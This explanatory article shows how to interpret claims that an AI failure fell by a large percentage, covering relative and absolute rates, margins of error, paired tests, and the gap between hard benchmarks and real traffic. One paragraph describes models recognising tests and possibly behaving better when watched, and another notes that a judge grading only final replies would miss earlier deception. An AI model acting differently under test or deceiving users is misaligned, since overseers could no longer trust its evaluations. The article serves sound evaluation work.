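# How to read claims that an AI failure was reduced by a large percentage

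## What a claimed reduction says, and the terms needed to read it

Companies and researchers who build AI language models often announce that a change to a model has cut a failure, such as false statements, harmful replies or blackmail threats in a staged scenario, by a large percentage. The percentage usually comes from a test designed to provoke that failure. To judge the claim, a reader needs some arithmetic and some idea of how such tests work.

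In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* described a fix for what the company calls doom loops, in which a model repeats a phrase like "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches its length limit. An early version of the company's small model LFM2.5-2.6B produced such loops in 10.2% of its completions (the texts a model writes in response to prompts) on hard math and coding prompts. After the fix, the rate was 1.4%.

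It is correct to describe the fall in the loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4% as a drop of 8.8 percentage points, as an 86% reduction (8.8 ÷ 10.2), or as loops becoming roughly seven times rarer (10.2 ÷ 1.4). Calling it "a 9% reduction" would be a mistake, because it confuses percentage points with percent. A 9% reduction would have left the loop rate at about 9.3%.

The 86% figure doesn't show the starting rate. A model that went from 0.102% to 0.014% would also show an 86% reduction, but the fix would spare fewer than one completion in a thousand, against 88 in a thousand for Liquid AI's model. Some developers publish both the percentage reduction and the rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives a forecast drop of roughly 40% in disallowed mental health responses alongside the rates, 0.03% and 0.02%. Others publish only the percentage reduction. OpenAI's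 *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, promised 52.5% fewer hallucinated (made-up) claims than the previous model on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine and law. That could mean a fall from 40% to 19%, or from 0.4% to 0.19%.

### The terms

The examples in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The share of outputs, conversations or claims in a stated set that show the failure | 14 looping completions out of 1,000 make a failure rate of 1.4% |
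| Relative reduction | The fall in the failure rate divided by the old rate | 10% to 1% is a 90% relative reduction |
| Absolute reduction | The old rate minus the new rate, in percentage points | 10% to 1% is 9 points |
| Base rate | How often the failure, or the situation that can produce it, occurs in a stated population such as ordinary use | One chat in 200 on a homework site contains a hard math problem |
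| Narrow failure benchmark | A test set built to provoke and count one kind of failure | 500 long listing tasks that tempt a model to repeat itself |
| Mitigation | A change to a model or product meant to make a failure rarer | Extra training that steers a model away from the words that start loops |
| Detector | Whatever decides that an output is a failure: a rule, a classifier, a language model or a person | A script that flags any passage that appears four times in a row |
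| Judge | A detector that is itself a language model following a written rubric | A model that reads each medical answer and marks false statements against written criteria |

### How a developer arrives at the percentage

To measure a reduction, a developer chooses prompts, samples outputs from the old and new models, runs a detector over both sets, and divides the new model's rate of detected failures by the old model's. The developer's choices at each step can change the result.

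A model's loop rate depends most on the prompts used to test it. Liquid AI used a mix of reasoning-heavy prompts, and its engineers note that small models loop more on hard problems. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used prompts for long factual lists, such as every episode of a TV series or the 151 original Pokémon, and reported loop rates as high as 95% for Google's Gemma 4 models. The models differ, so the 95% can't be compared directly with Liquid AI's 10.2%. Each rate applies only to the models and prompts tested.

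Liquid AI's baseline was an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development, so the 10.2% doesn't describe a finished product. The developer also sets the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature zero, known as greedy sampling, the model always picks the most likely token, so it can't escape a loop once one has started. Liquid AI found that lower temperatures made looping worse.

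The length limit on answers can change the headline percentage, even when each measurement is fair. In *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, the pseudonymous developer jiguack applied Liquid AI's method to Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on 153 math problems. With answers capped at about 8,000 tokens, the loop rate fell from 48.4% to 19.6%, a relative reduction of 60%. With a cap of about 32,000 tokens and a larger memory allowance, the same training reduced the rate from 57.5% to 34.0%, a relative reduction of 41%.

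Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. A mechanical rule is enough for loops. When Liquid AI collected its training examples, it counted a passage as a loop if it repeated at least four times over at least 60 characters. For most failures people worry about, a person or a model has to read the text and judge it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior and used another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, to judge all of them. The judge labeled only the last reply in each conversation, so a model that deceived a user early on and behaved well at the end would have passed.

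Last comes the division, which needs a denominator. Liquid AI counted completions. OpenAI's 52.5% counts hallucinated claims, and that leaves a gap, because OpenAI also describes the new model's answers as tighter. Suppose the old model makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the new one makes 50, 5 of them false. It has produced 50% fewer false claims, yet one claim in ten is wrong in both cases. The announcement gives no totals, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement is accuracy and how much is brevity. (Brevity may still help the user, who meets fewer falsehoods per answer. It is just a different improvement.)

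### Why developers test on hard cases

Developers usually fill a test with difficult prompts because finding rare failures with ordinary prompts would take too many of them, not because they want to rig the result.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, would violate the company's harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. At that rate, a developer who wanted 100 violations to compare two versions would have to collect and grade about 1.2 million turns. On a test set that provoked the violation one time in ten, 1,000 responses would be enough. Ordinary traffic hardly helps with rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A developer who simulated a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of seeing it even once.

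*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a released model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its developer tested, so a modest sample of typical prompts can produce no failures even when users will certainly encounter some. Before release, the new model also has no ordinary traffic to sample.

Easy tests also can't rank two versions of a model that both pass 99.9% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that models had come close to perfect scores on the company's earlier standard tests, and that it built the replacements around cases its existing models still handled badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds that hard cases let the company measure progress more precisely than typical ones do.

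Hard prompt sets are a sound way to compare versions, but they don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI says in the Astra card that the error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic". *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to estimate a model's actual probability of failing with less computation than plain sampling. The method repeatedly shifts sampling toward half-written responses that look likely to end in the failure.

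### Four claims that one percentage can seem to support

Someone who quotes the 86% may have any of these in mind:

1. The model does better on this test.
2. It fails less in ordinary use.
3. Its underlying tendency to fail is weaker.
4. The method works on other models.

Evidence for one of them doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes this point about AI testing in general, using legal research tools as an example. Vendors advertised these tools as hallucination-free because they looked up documents before answering. This was a reasonable argument about the design, but the vendors had no evidence about results. When researchers later measured the tools' answers, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

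The percentage comes closest to proving that the new version performed better on the test. Even that requires both versions to have faced the same prompts, settings and detector, with enough completions to rule out luck. Liquid AI doesn't report the number of completions. A drop from 10.2% to 1.4% would be unlikely to happen by chance in a reasonably large set, but with 50 completions it would mean about five loops versus one, which could be luck.

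A claim about ordinary use needs evidence from ordinary use, because hard tests can predict it poorly. Williams and colleagues checked whether results on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted what happened after release. For the kinds of disallowed content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. When the researchers instead replayed a representative sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply, the results predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

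That comparison covers one company and a modest number of categories. It also concerns whole new models, which differ from their predecessors in many ways, and the effect of a single targeted fix for looping could well carry over better from the test to real use. Still, the comparison is enough to show that a lower failure rate on a hard test doesn't by itself establish a lower rate for users.

Reductions in failures like deception or blackmail are also harder to interpret because a model might behave differently if it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. A model that can tell the difference could improve on tests without improving in real conversations.

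The claim about an underlying tendency is harder to support, because nobody can measure a tendency directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which a test can observe, from a construct, an abstract property that people infer from observations. If a system solves International Math Olympiad problems, for example, the claim that it has "human-level mathematical reasoning" needs far more support than the claim that it will answer textbook linear algebra questions well. In Liquid AI's case, the loop rate on a set of prompts is a criterion, while "the model is less prone to getting stuck" is a claim about a construct.

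Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that a narrow edit can fix the loops but probably can't cure them. Liquid AI reports that after one round of training, other tokens can start new loops elsewhere, which a further round then has to target, and that training for too long often created new looping problems. These findings don't contradict the 1.4%, but they suggest that a model can stop looping in its usual ways and still keep some of the disposition to loop. To support the stronger claim, a developer would want to see the improvement hold on unfamiliar kinds of prompt and at other settings, and ideally in other failures with the same suspected cause.

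Weak links of this kind are also common outside research on looping. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters* (2025), and warn that unrecognized gaps between a test's tasks and what it is supposed to measure lead to poorly supported claims. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a plain-language guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly the developer claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

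Liquid AI also tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B, where loops fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy sampling, a relative reduction of 96%. This is evidence that the method isn't specific to the company's own model. With jiguack's version for the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the reduction was 60% at best, and 34.0% of completions still looped in the longer runs, by a generous count. The method has therefore helped on all three models, but a reader could not have predicted the size of the other two reductions from the original 86%.

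## Working out the rates, the counts and the margin of error

Anyone who has both failure rates can work out the size of a reduction in three ways. With *p* for the old rate and *q* for the new one:

- Relative reduction = (p − q) ÷ p
- Absolute reduction = p − q
- Uses per failure avoided = 1 ÷ (p − q)

The last formula gives the number of uses over which the mitigation prevents one failure on average. A "use" can be an output, a conversation or a claim, depending on the unit used for the rates. Doctors compare treatments with the same quantity, called the number needed to treat. Liquid AI's drop of 8.8 points is 0.088 as a fraction, so its fix prevented about one loop per 11 test completions.

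These three reductions are all 90%:

| Old rate | New rate | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Uses per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 90% | 45 points | about 2 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.9 points | about 111 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 90% | 0.009 points | about 11,111 |

Even the reduction in the bottom row would avoid 90,000 failures over a billion replies, which matters a lot if the failure is dangerous.

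Rounding can make this calculation inaccurate when the rates are small. OpenAI forecast that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. That is a 33% reduction, but the company gave a figure of roughly 40%. The company's figure is consistent with the rounded rates, because a rate that rounds to 0.03% could be anything from 0.025% to 0.035%, and one that rounds to 0.02% could be anything from 0.015% to 0.025%. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from nothing to 57%.

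Readers who get only the relative figure have to guess the underlying rates. In 2019 BBC News ran a health story in two versions and assigned visitors to one at random. In one version, eating mushrooms lowered the chance of mild cognitive impairment by 50%. In the other, the chance fell from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) measured what readers took from each. When asked about the higher of the two risks, readers who saw the percentage were off by 16.1 points on average, while those who saw the plain numbers were off by 5.6.

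The comparison is a bit uneven, since one group had to guess and the other only had to remember. Although 97% of the readers got the risks wrong, their guesses weren't skewed in one direction, and the median of 17 in 100 was close to the truth. But BBC readers probably had some everyday sense of how common memory problems are. Few people have a similar sense of how often a chatbot invents a legal precedent, so their guesses about AI failures may well be worse.

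### How much of the reduction could be luck

A failure rate on a test is an estimate, and another batch of outputs would give a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For a relative reduction, the usual method uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates, because chance errors are roughly symmetrical in the logarithm but not in the ratio itself.

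Suppose the old version fails *a* times in *m* outputs and the new version fails *b* times in *n*.

1. Divide the new rate by the old one: R = (b ÷ n) ÷ (a ÷ m). The relative reduction is 1 − R.
2. Work out the standard error of the logarithm of R, a measure of how far chance typically moves it: s = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n).
3. Divide R by e^(1.96 × s), and then multiply R by the same number. This gives the two ends of the interval for R.
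4. Subtract each end from 1 to get the interval for the reduction.

If there are 100 failures in 1,000 outputs before a fix and 20 in 1,000 after it, R is 0.2 and the reduction is 80%. The standard error is √(0.01 − 0.001 + 0.05 − 0.001), or 0.241, and the number in step 3 is about 1.60. The interval for R therefore runs from about 0.125 to 0.32, and the interval for the reduction runs from about 68% to 88%.

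If there were instead 10 failures in 1,000 before the fix and 2 in 1,000 after it, the reduction is still 80%, but the standard error is 0.773, the number in step 3 is 4.55, and the interval runs from about 9% to 96%. The fix probably reduced failures, but the reduction could be small or nearly complete.

The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of failures, and much less on the number of outputs. Very effective fixes are therefore hard to measure precisely, because they leave few failures to count, but this doesn't necessarily weaken the claim. If failures fall from 100 to 2, the interval for the reduction is about 92% to 99.5%. The test can't show whether the true reduction is 93% or 99%, but for most purposes the difference doesn't matter.

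The margin of error on Liquid AI's 86% reduction depends heavily on the number of completions per version, which is missing. With 500, the published rates would mean 51 loops before the change and 7 after, and the interval would be a reduction of about 70% to 94%. With only 50, the interval would run from a 98% reduction to a 65% *increase*.

A reader can sometimes recover the counts from the rates. All four of jiguack's loop rates match whole numbers out of the 153 math problems, which fits one attempt per problem. If so, the count fell from 74 to 30 with the short cap on answers and from 88 to 52 with the long one. The first drop, a 60% reduction, has an interval of about 42% to 72%, and the second, a 41% reduction, has one of about 23% to 54%, so chance could account for some of the gap between them.

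### When the new version never fails

The formula can't be used if the new version produces no failures, because *b* is zero and 1/b is undefined. The rule of three instead gives a plausible upper limit for the true failure rate, which is 3 ÷ n after *n* outputs with no failures. A claimed 100% reduction based on 0 failures in 300 outputs is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%.

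The rule gives the highest failure rate at which a clean run would still have at least a 5% chance of happening. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean outputs in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A run of 300 outputs without a failure is stronger evidence of improvement when the old failure rate was high. If the old version failed 30% of the time, even a new rate of 1% would be a 97% reduction. If the old version failed 1% of the time, an unchanged model would still produce 300 outputs without a failure about one time in 20. To show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 outputs without one.

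Published error bars can hide this problem. The textbook standard error for a rate, √(r(1 − r) ÷ n), is exactly zero when there are no failures, even though the true failure rate may not be. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For 0 failures in 300, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 1.3%, a little higher than the rule of three gives because it allows for error on both sides.

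Bowyer and colleagues found that, in simulated tests of 100 questions, 95% intervals from the textbook formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They consider the formula adequate for tests with thousands of questions, but even then it can be unreliable when failures are rare. For 2 failures in 1,000, the interval starts below zero, which is an impossible failure rate.

### Repeated samples from one prompt

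The calculations so far treat each output as independent evidence, but developers often sample several answers to each prompt, and those answers may not be independent.

A test might have 100 prompts and collect 10 answers to each. If ten of the prompts always cause a loop and the other ninety never do, the developer will count 100 loops in 1,000 answers. Repeated answers to the same prompt add no information in this case, so the test has only 100 independent observations. The standard error of the 10% loop rate is therefore 3 percentage points, whereas a formula that assumes 1,000 independent answers would give 0.95. If every prompt instead has the same 10% chance of causing a loop, the answers count as 1,000 independent observations. Users would notice the difference, because asking again would usually work in the second case.

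*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates how much an AI agent's behavior varies between attempts from how uncertain the benchmark's estimate is. Variation between attempts can be large on its own. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, notes that when one model is tested twice, its two results can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

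The margin of error can also come out too small when a test has groups of related questions and they are treated as independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Anthropic's Evan Miller looks at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages roughly triples the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

When a test collects several answers per prompt, the results for each prompt should be averaged before the standard error is calculated across prompts. In an example where the prompts range evenly from easy to hard, Miller shows that taking four answers per prompt instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but that no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more prompts.

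Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature as a shortcut to steadier results, because it changes the behavior being tested. It would be an especially bad idea when measuring loops, since Liquid AI's model looped more at low temperatures.

### Comparing the same prompts

A comparison is more precise when both versions are tested on the same prompts. A prompt that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and pairing the results prompt by prompt cancels out that shared difficulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Wang in which pairing made a comparison several times more powerful, meaning more likely to detect a real difference.

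For pass-or-fail results, the standard paired method is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the result changed between versions. If the fix did nothing, each of these prompts is as likely to have got worse as to have got better. The test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version to check whether an optimized copy of a model performs worse than the original.

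In the earlier example, failures fell from 10 in 1,000 to 2. If the old version also failed on the two prompts that still fail, then 8 prompts got better and none got worse. The chance of a fair coin landing heads 8 times in 8 tosses is 1 in 256, or 0.4%. If the old version handled those two prompts correctly, then 10 got better and 2 got worse, and the chance of at least 10 heads in 12 tosses is 1.9%. The headline is an 80% reduction in both cases, and only the prompt-by-prompt results can show which one happened.

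OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses an exact paired McNemar test to compare the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant. On difficult prompts about hate, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, an 80% increase that was not statistically significant. On sexual content, a smaller increase of 36%, from 14.3% to 19.4%, was significant. The card's text doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but a smaller set of hate prompts would explain the pattern. OpenAI calls the new model "comparable" to the old one in the categories without a significant change. That is too generous for hate, because a result consistent with no change may also be consistent with a near-doubling.

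### Variation between judges and training runs

The intervals above cover only chance variation in the outputs, not other sources of error such as the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) accounted for those choices in tests of safety and political ideology, and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. If the smaller of those corrections applied to the fall from 100 failures to 20, the interval of 68% to 88% would widen to about 45% to 93%. That is probably too wide, because using the same judge on both versions should cancel some of this error.

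Training also adds random variation. A number called the seed determines random choices such as the order in which the model sees its examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 paper, compares sets of five models that went through the same extra training with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though randomness in sampling the answers may have contributed to the difference. A developer who compared those two models could credit an 11% reduction to a fix that did nothing.

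A swing of that size could easily explain a 10% improvement, but it wouldn't explain Liquid AI's fall from 10.2% to 1.4%. Someone choosing a released model doesn't need to worry much about this, because the tested model is the one they will get. But anyone who wants to apply the *method* to their own model should look for the average result across several training runs, not the best one.

### Per claim, per answer or per word

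OpenAI reported a 52.5% fall in hallucinated claims. According to the system card, a grading model with web access looked for factual errors, and OpenAI measured both the share of claims containing an error and the share of responses containing at least one. The card shows these rates in a chart, but its text doesn't give the number of prompts or claims. OpenAI doesn't specify in either the card or the announcement which measure the 52.5% is based on.

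If the 52.5% compares totals or averages per answer, rather than shares of claims, the length of the answers matters. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's New Default Model* (2026) reported that the model used roughly 30.2% fewer words, but OpenAI's announcement gave that figure for a single example, in which a user asks how to tell a coworker to stop talking so much. The figure isn't an average and doesn't concern medical or legal questions, so it can't show how much length affected the 52.5%.

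As a hypothetical, suppose OpenAI counted errors per answer and the new model's answers to the same high-stakes prompts were 30% shorter. For every 100 errors the old model made, the new one would make 47.5, in 70% as many words. Dividing 0.475 by 0.70 gives 0.68, so errors per word would have fallen by about 32%, not 52.5%.

But the new model's answers may have been longer. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, OpenAI reports that they averaged 1,922 characters, about 11% more than the old model's 1,724. On the version for clinicians, they were 21% longer. If the high-stakes answers also grew by 11%, the fall in errors per word would be about 57%. Correcting for length could make the reduction larger or smaller, and doing it properly would require the lengths of the answers to the high-stakes prompts.

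Counting responses with at least one error gives another percentage. Suppose a model's error rate per claim falls from 2% to 1%, a 50% reduction, and errors occur independently. In answers of 20 claims, the share with at least one error falls from 33% to 18%, a 45% reduction. In answers of 100 claims, it falls from 87% to 63%, a 27% reduction. A lawyer who checks every citation will care about errors per claim, while a patient who reads one answer and acts on it has more reason to care whether that answer contains any error.

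### Compared with what?

The 52.5% figure compares GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous default model in ChatGPT. (OpenAI never released a GPT-5.4 Instant.) This is the right comparison for a user who wants to know whether the default got better, but it can't show which of the many changes between the two models caused the reduction. The baseline can also change. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of its older models, so their scores may differ from the ones it published at launch.

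To credit a particular fix, a developer has to test the same model with and without it, as Liquid AI did. A buyer might also want the fix compared with a cheap alternative. Halving the failure rate with an expensive round of training isn't much of an achievement if adding one sentence to the prompt also halves it. For loops, the obvious cheap alternative is a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens.

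Leaving out the version without the fix is particularly misleading when something else can prevent the same failure. A guardrail is a separate filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach a model, but the model may also refuse those requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately. They tested one text-reading guardrail with two models, using 100 harmful prompts in each test. The guardrail accounted for 0% of the refusals when the harmful request was in an image, 41% to 45% when it was in disguised text, and 99% when the researchers let the guardrail read the request without its disguise. Anyone who looked only at total refusals would have credited all of them to the guardrail in each case.

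Even a correct count of who refused doesn't show what the guardrail changed, since the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. Measuring the guardrail's effect also requires a run without it. On one Qwen model, requests in images succeeded 4% of the time with a text-only guardrail and 6% without it, so the guardrail made little difference. Zhang and colleagues got a much clearer result on Pixtral-12B, because that model answers many of these requests when nothing stops it. The success rate was 60% with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with one that could read images.

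## Converting a test result into failures in ordinary use

Even a precise failure rate with a fair baseline applies only to the prompts in the test. To learn how a fix affects users, a reader also has to know how often users send similar prompts and how the model performs on all other prompts. In October 2025, OpenAI published unusually full figures for one fix, including estimates from real traffic, so readers can directly compare results on a hard test with those in ordinary use.

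On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's responses or giving advice. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), responses that fell short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common.

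OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. It measured the new model's improvement in three ways. In real traffic, the rate of responses that didn't fully comply with its standards fell by 65%. On an automated test of more than 1,000 challenging conversations, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a relative reduction of 89%. Clinicians who reviewed 677 responses found 39% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

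OpenAI gave the same figures for two other areas:

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Reduction in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Failure rate on the automated test | 73% to 8% | 23% to 9% | 50% to 3% |
| Reduction on the automated test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
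| Reduction found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630 responses) | 42% (507 responses) |

The clinicians' row compares the new model with GPT-4o, while the traffic and test figures compare it with the August 15 version of GPT-5. Because the baselines differ, differences in method, such as stricter grading by clinicians than by the automated grader, can't fully explain the gap between 39% and 89%.

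But the older baseline probably doesn't explain why the clinicians' figure is so low. OpenAI had already reported that the August GPT-5 gave fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o was the worse model, comparing against it should have produced a larger reduction. The choice of conversations is a more likely cause, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the automated test around cases its existing models handled badly.

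The traffic and test figures share a baseline, so the gap between them is easier to interpret. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% on the test and 65% in real traffic. For every 100 failures by the old model, the new one still produced 11 on the test and 35 in traffic, about three times as many, which can be easy to miss when comparing the percentages. For self-harm, the improvement was slightly smaller on the test than in traffic, possibly because the traffic figure covers the whole product. OpenAI credits that figure to additional safeguards as well as the new model, and the company had also started sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

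OpenAI says it chose test conversations that were likely to make the model fail, so the 73% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT mishandled users with signs of psychosis.

### Counting expected failures

The number of failures to expect in ordinary use is a product of three terms:

Expected failures = uses × base rate × failure rate

Here the base rate is that of the risky situation, and the failure rate covers only the uses that involve it.

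By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If 0.01% of those messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, that is about 250,000 a day. This rough estimate includes some false positives.

The third term is missing. OpenAI published the relative fall in the real-traffic failure rate but not the rate itself, before or after the update. All the rows in this table fit what it published:

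| Assumed old failure rate in these conversations | Failures a day before | Failures a day after a 65% reduction | Failures avoided a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125,000 | 43,750 | 81,250 |
| 5% | 12,500 | 4,375 | 8,125 |
| 0.5% | 1,250 | about 440 | about 810 |

So a reader can't tell whether the update prevented 800 bad responses a day or 80,000.

Filling the gap with a number from another source can produce an impossible failure rate. Williams and colleagues later measured failure rates in real traffic for OpenAI's Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking encouraged unhealthy dependence in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI estimated in October that about 30 of every 100,000 messages show heightened emotional attachment. Dividing the first number by the second gives a failure rate of 107%.

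Both numbers could be right. They come from different models and different months, and the later one leaves out business accounts and conversations with attached files. A model can also encourage dependence in a user who has shown no sign of it. The three terms have to describe the same population, which in practice usually means taking them from the same source.

The failure rate and the number it is multiplied by must also use the same unit. If 700 million people used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025, as United Nations University reports, then 0.07% of them is 490,000 people. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% of a week's messages is 1.75 million, or between three and four for each of those 490,000 people. If the model failed on 5% of such messages, and the failures were independent, someone who sent four of them in a week would have a 19% chance of getting at least one bad response. Multiplying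 the number of users by a failure rate per message would therefore greatly understate how many people get a bad response.

OpenAI disclosed less in the later *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes an update that helps the model detect risk building up over a long conversation. On tests of challenging cases, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no underlying rates, base rates or results from real traffic.

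These are also increases in success, not reductions in failure. A 50% increase in safe responses could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which cuts failures by 75%, or from 20% to 30%, which cuts them by only 12.5%. Since safe responses can't exceed 100%, a 50% increase does mean they started at no more than 67%, so the old version must have failed at least a third of these tests.

### When a relative reduction carries over

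Suppose people send a model several kinds of prompt. For each kind *i*, let *wᵢ* be its share of ordinary use, *pᵢ* its old failure rate and *rᵢ* the relative reduction that the fix achieves on it. Then:

- Old failure rate in use = Σ wᵢpᵢ
- New failure rate in use = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − rᵢ)
- Relative reduction in use = Σ wᵢpᵢrᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢpᵢ

The last line is an average of the reductions for each kind of prompt, weighted by how many failures that kind caused before the fix. The same formula gives the reduction on a test if the test's mix of prompts replaces the *wᵢ*. Except by coincidence, the two reductions are equal only if the fix works equally well on every kind of prompt or the test has the same mix of prompts as ordinary use.

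Prompts that never produce the failure drop out of the formula because their *pᵢ* is zero. A test about psychosis can therefore leave out recipes and tax questions without distorting the relative reduction, but leaving out milder conversations in which the model also fails can distort it.

Here is an invented example. Hard prompts make up 0.1% of use, and a fix cuts their failure rate from 50% to 5%. All other prompts fail 0.2% of the time, and the fix does nothing for them. Over a million uses:

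| | Uses | Old failures | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| All other prompts | 999,000 | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,498 | 2,048 |

A benchmark made of the hard prompts would show a 90% reduction in failures, but users would see a reduction of about 18%, because the hard prompts caused only a fifth of the failures in ordinary use and 90% of a fifth is 18%.

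The share of real failures that comes from prompts like those in the test therefore matters most. If the other prompts failed 0.01% of the time instead of 0.2%, the hard prompts would cause most of the failures, and users would see a 75% reduction. But if the fix raised the failure rate on other prompts from 0.2% to 0.25%, total failures would rise by about 2% even though failures on the benchmark still fell by 90%.

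If a developer reports failure rates separately for each kind of prompt, readers can redo this calculation for their own use. For example, if hard prompts made up 5% of a crisis service's traffic, its failures would fall by 84% at the failure rates in the table. To estimate its share of hard prompts, the service would need to sort a sample of its own conversations into the developer's categories, which is tedious but doesn't require access to the model's internals.

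Reweighting assumes that a test prompt of a given kind is about as hard as a real one of that kind, which isn't true of OpenAI's tests. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the test conversations as close to a worst case. They are typically very long, and their earlier turns already contain bad behavior from past models. A conversation in which a user mentions a strange belief in the first message is also a mental health conversation, but it is much easier for the model.

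### How hard tests have compared with real traffic

The GPT-5.1 card gives two examples in which a test and real traffic showed changes in opposite directions. On the emotional reliance test, the failure rate rose from 18.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 21.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but the newer model did better in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of real users. OpenAI reports high statistical confidence in that A/B result. On the mental health test, GPT-5.1 Instant failed 11.7% of the time, about twice the October model's 5.6%, while the A/B test showed a slight improvement. OpenAI had low confidence in this second A/B result because such failures are so rare that a small A/B test catches few of them.

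In those two cases the hard test was too pessimistic. Between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking it was too optimistic nearly across the board. Williams and colleagues list failure rates on the company's challenging prompts next to rates in real traffic, and the relative changes work out as follows:

| Kind of disallowed reply | Change on the hard test | Change in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | down 90% | down 23% |
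| Hate | down 87% | down 53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | down 53% | down 44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | down 49% | up 26% |
| Other sexual content | down 41% | up 67% |
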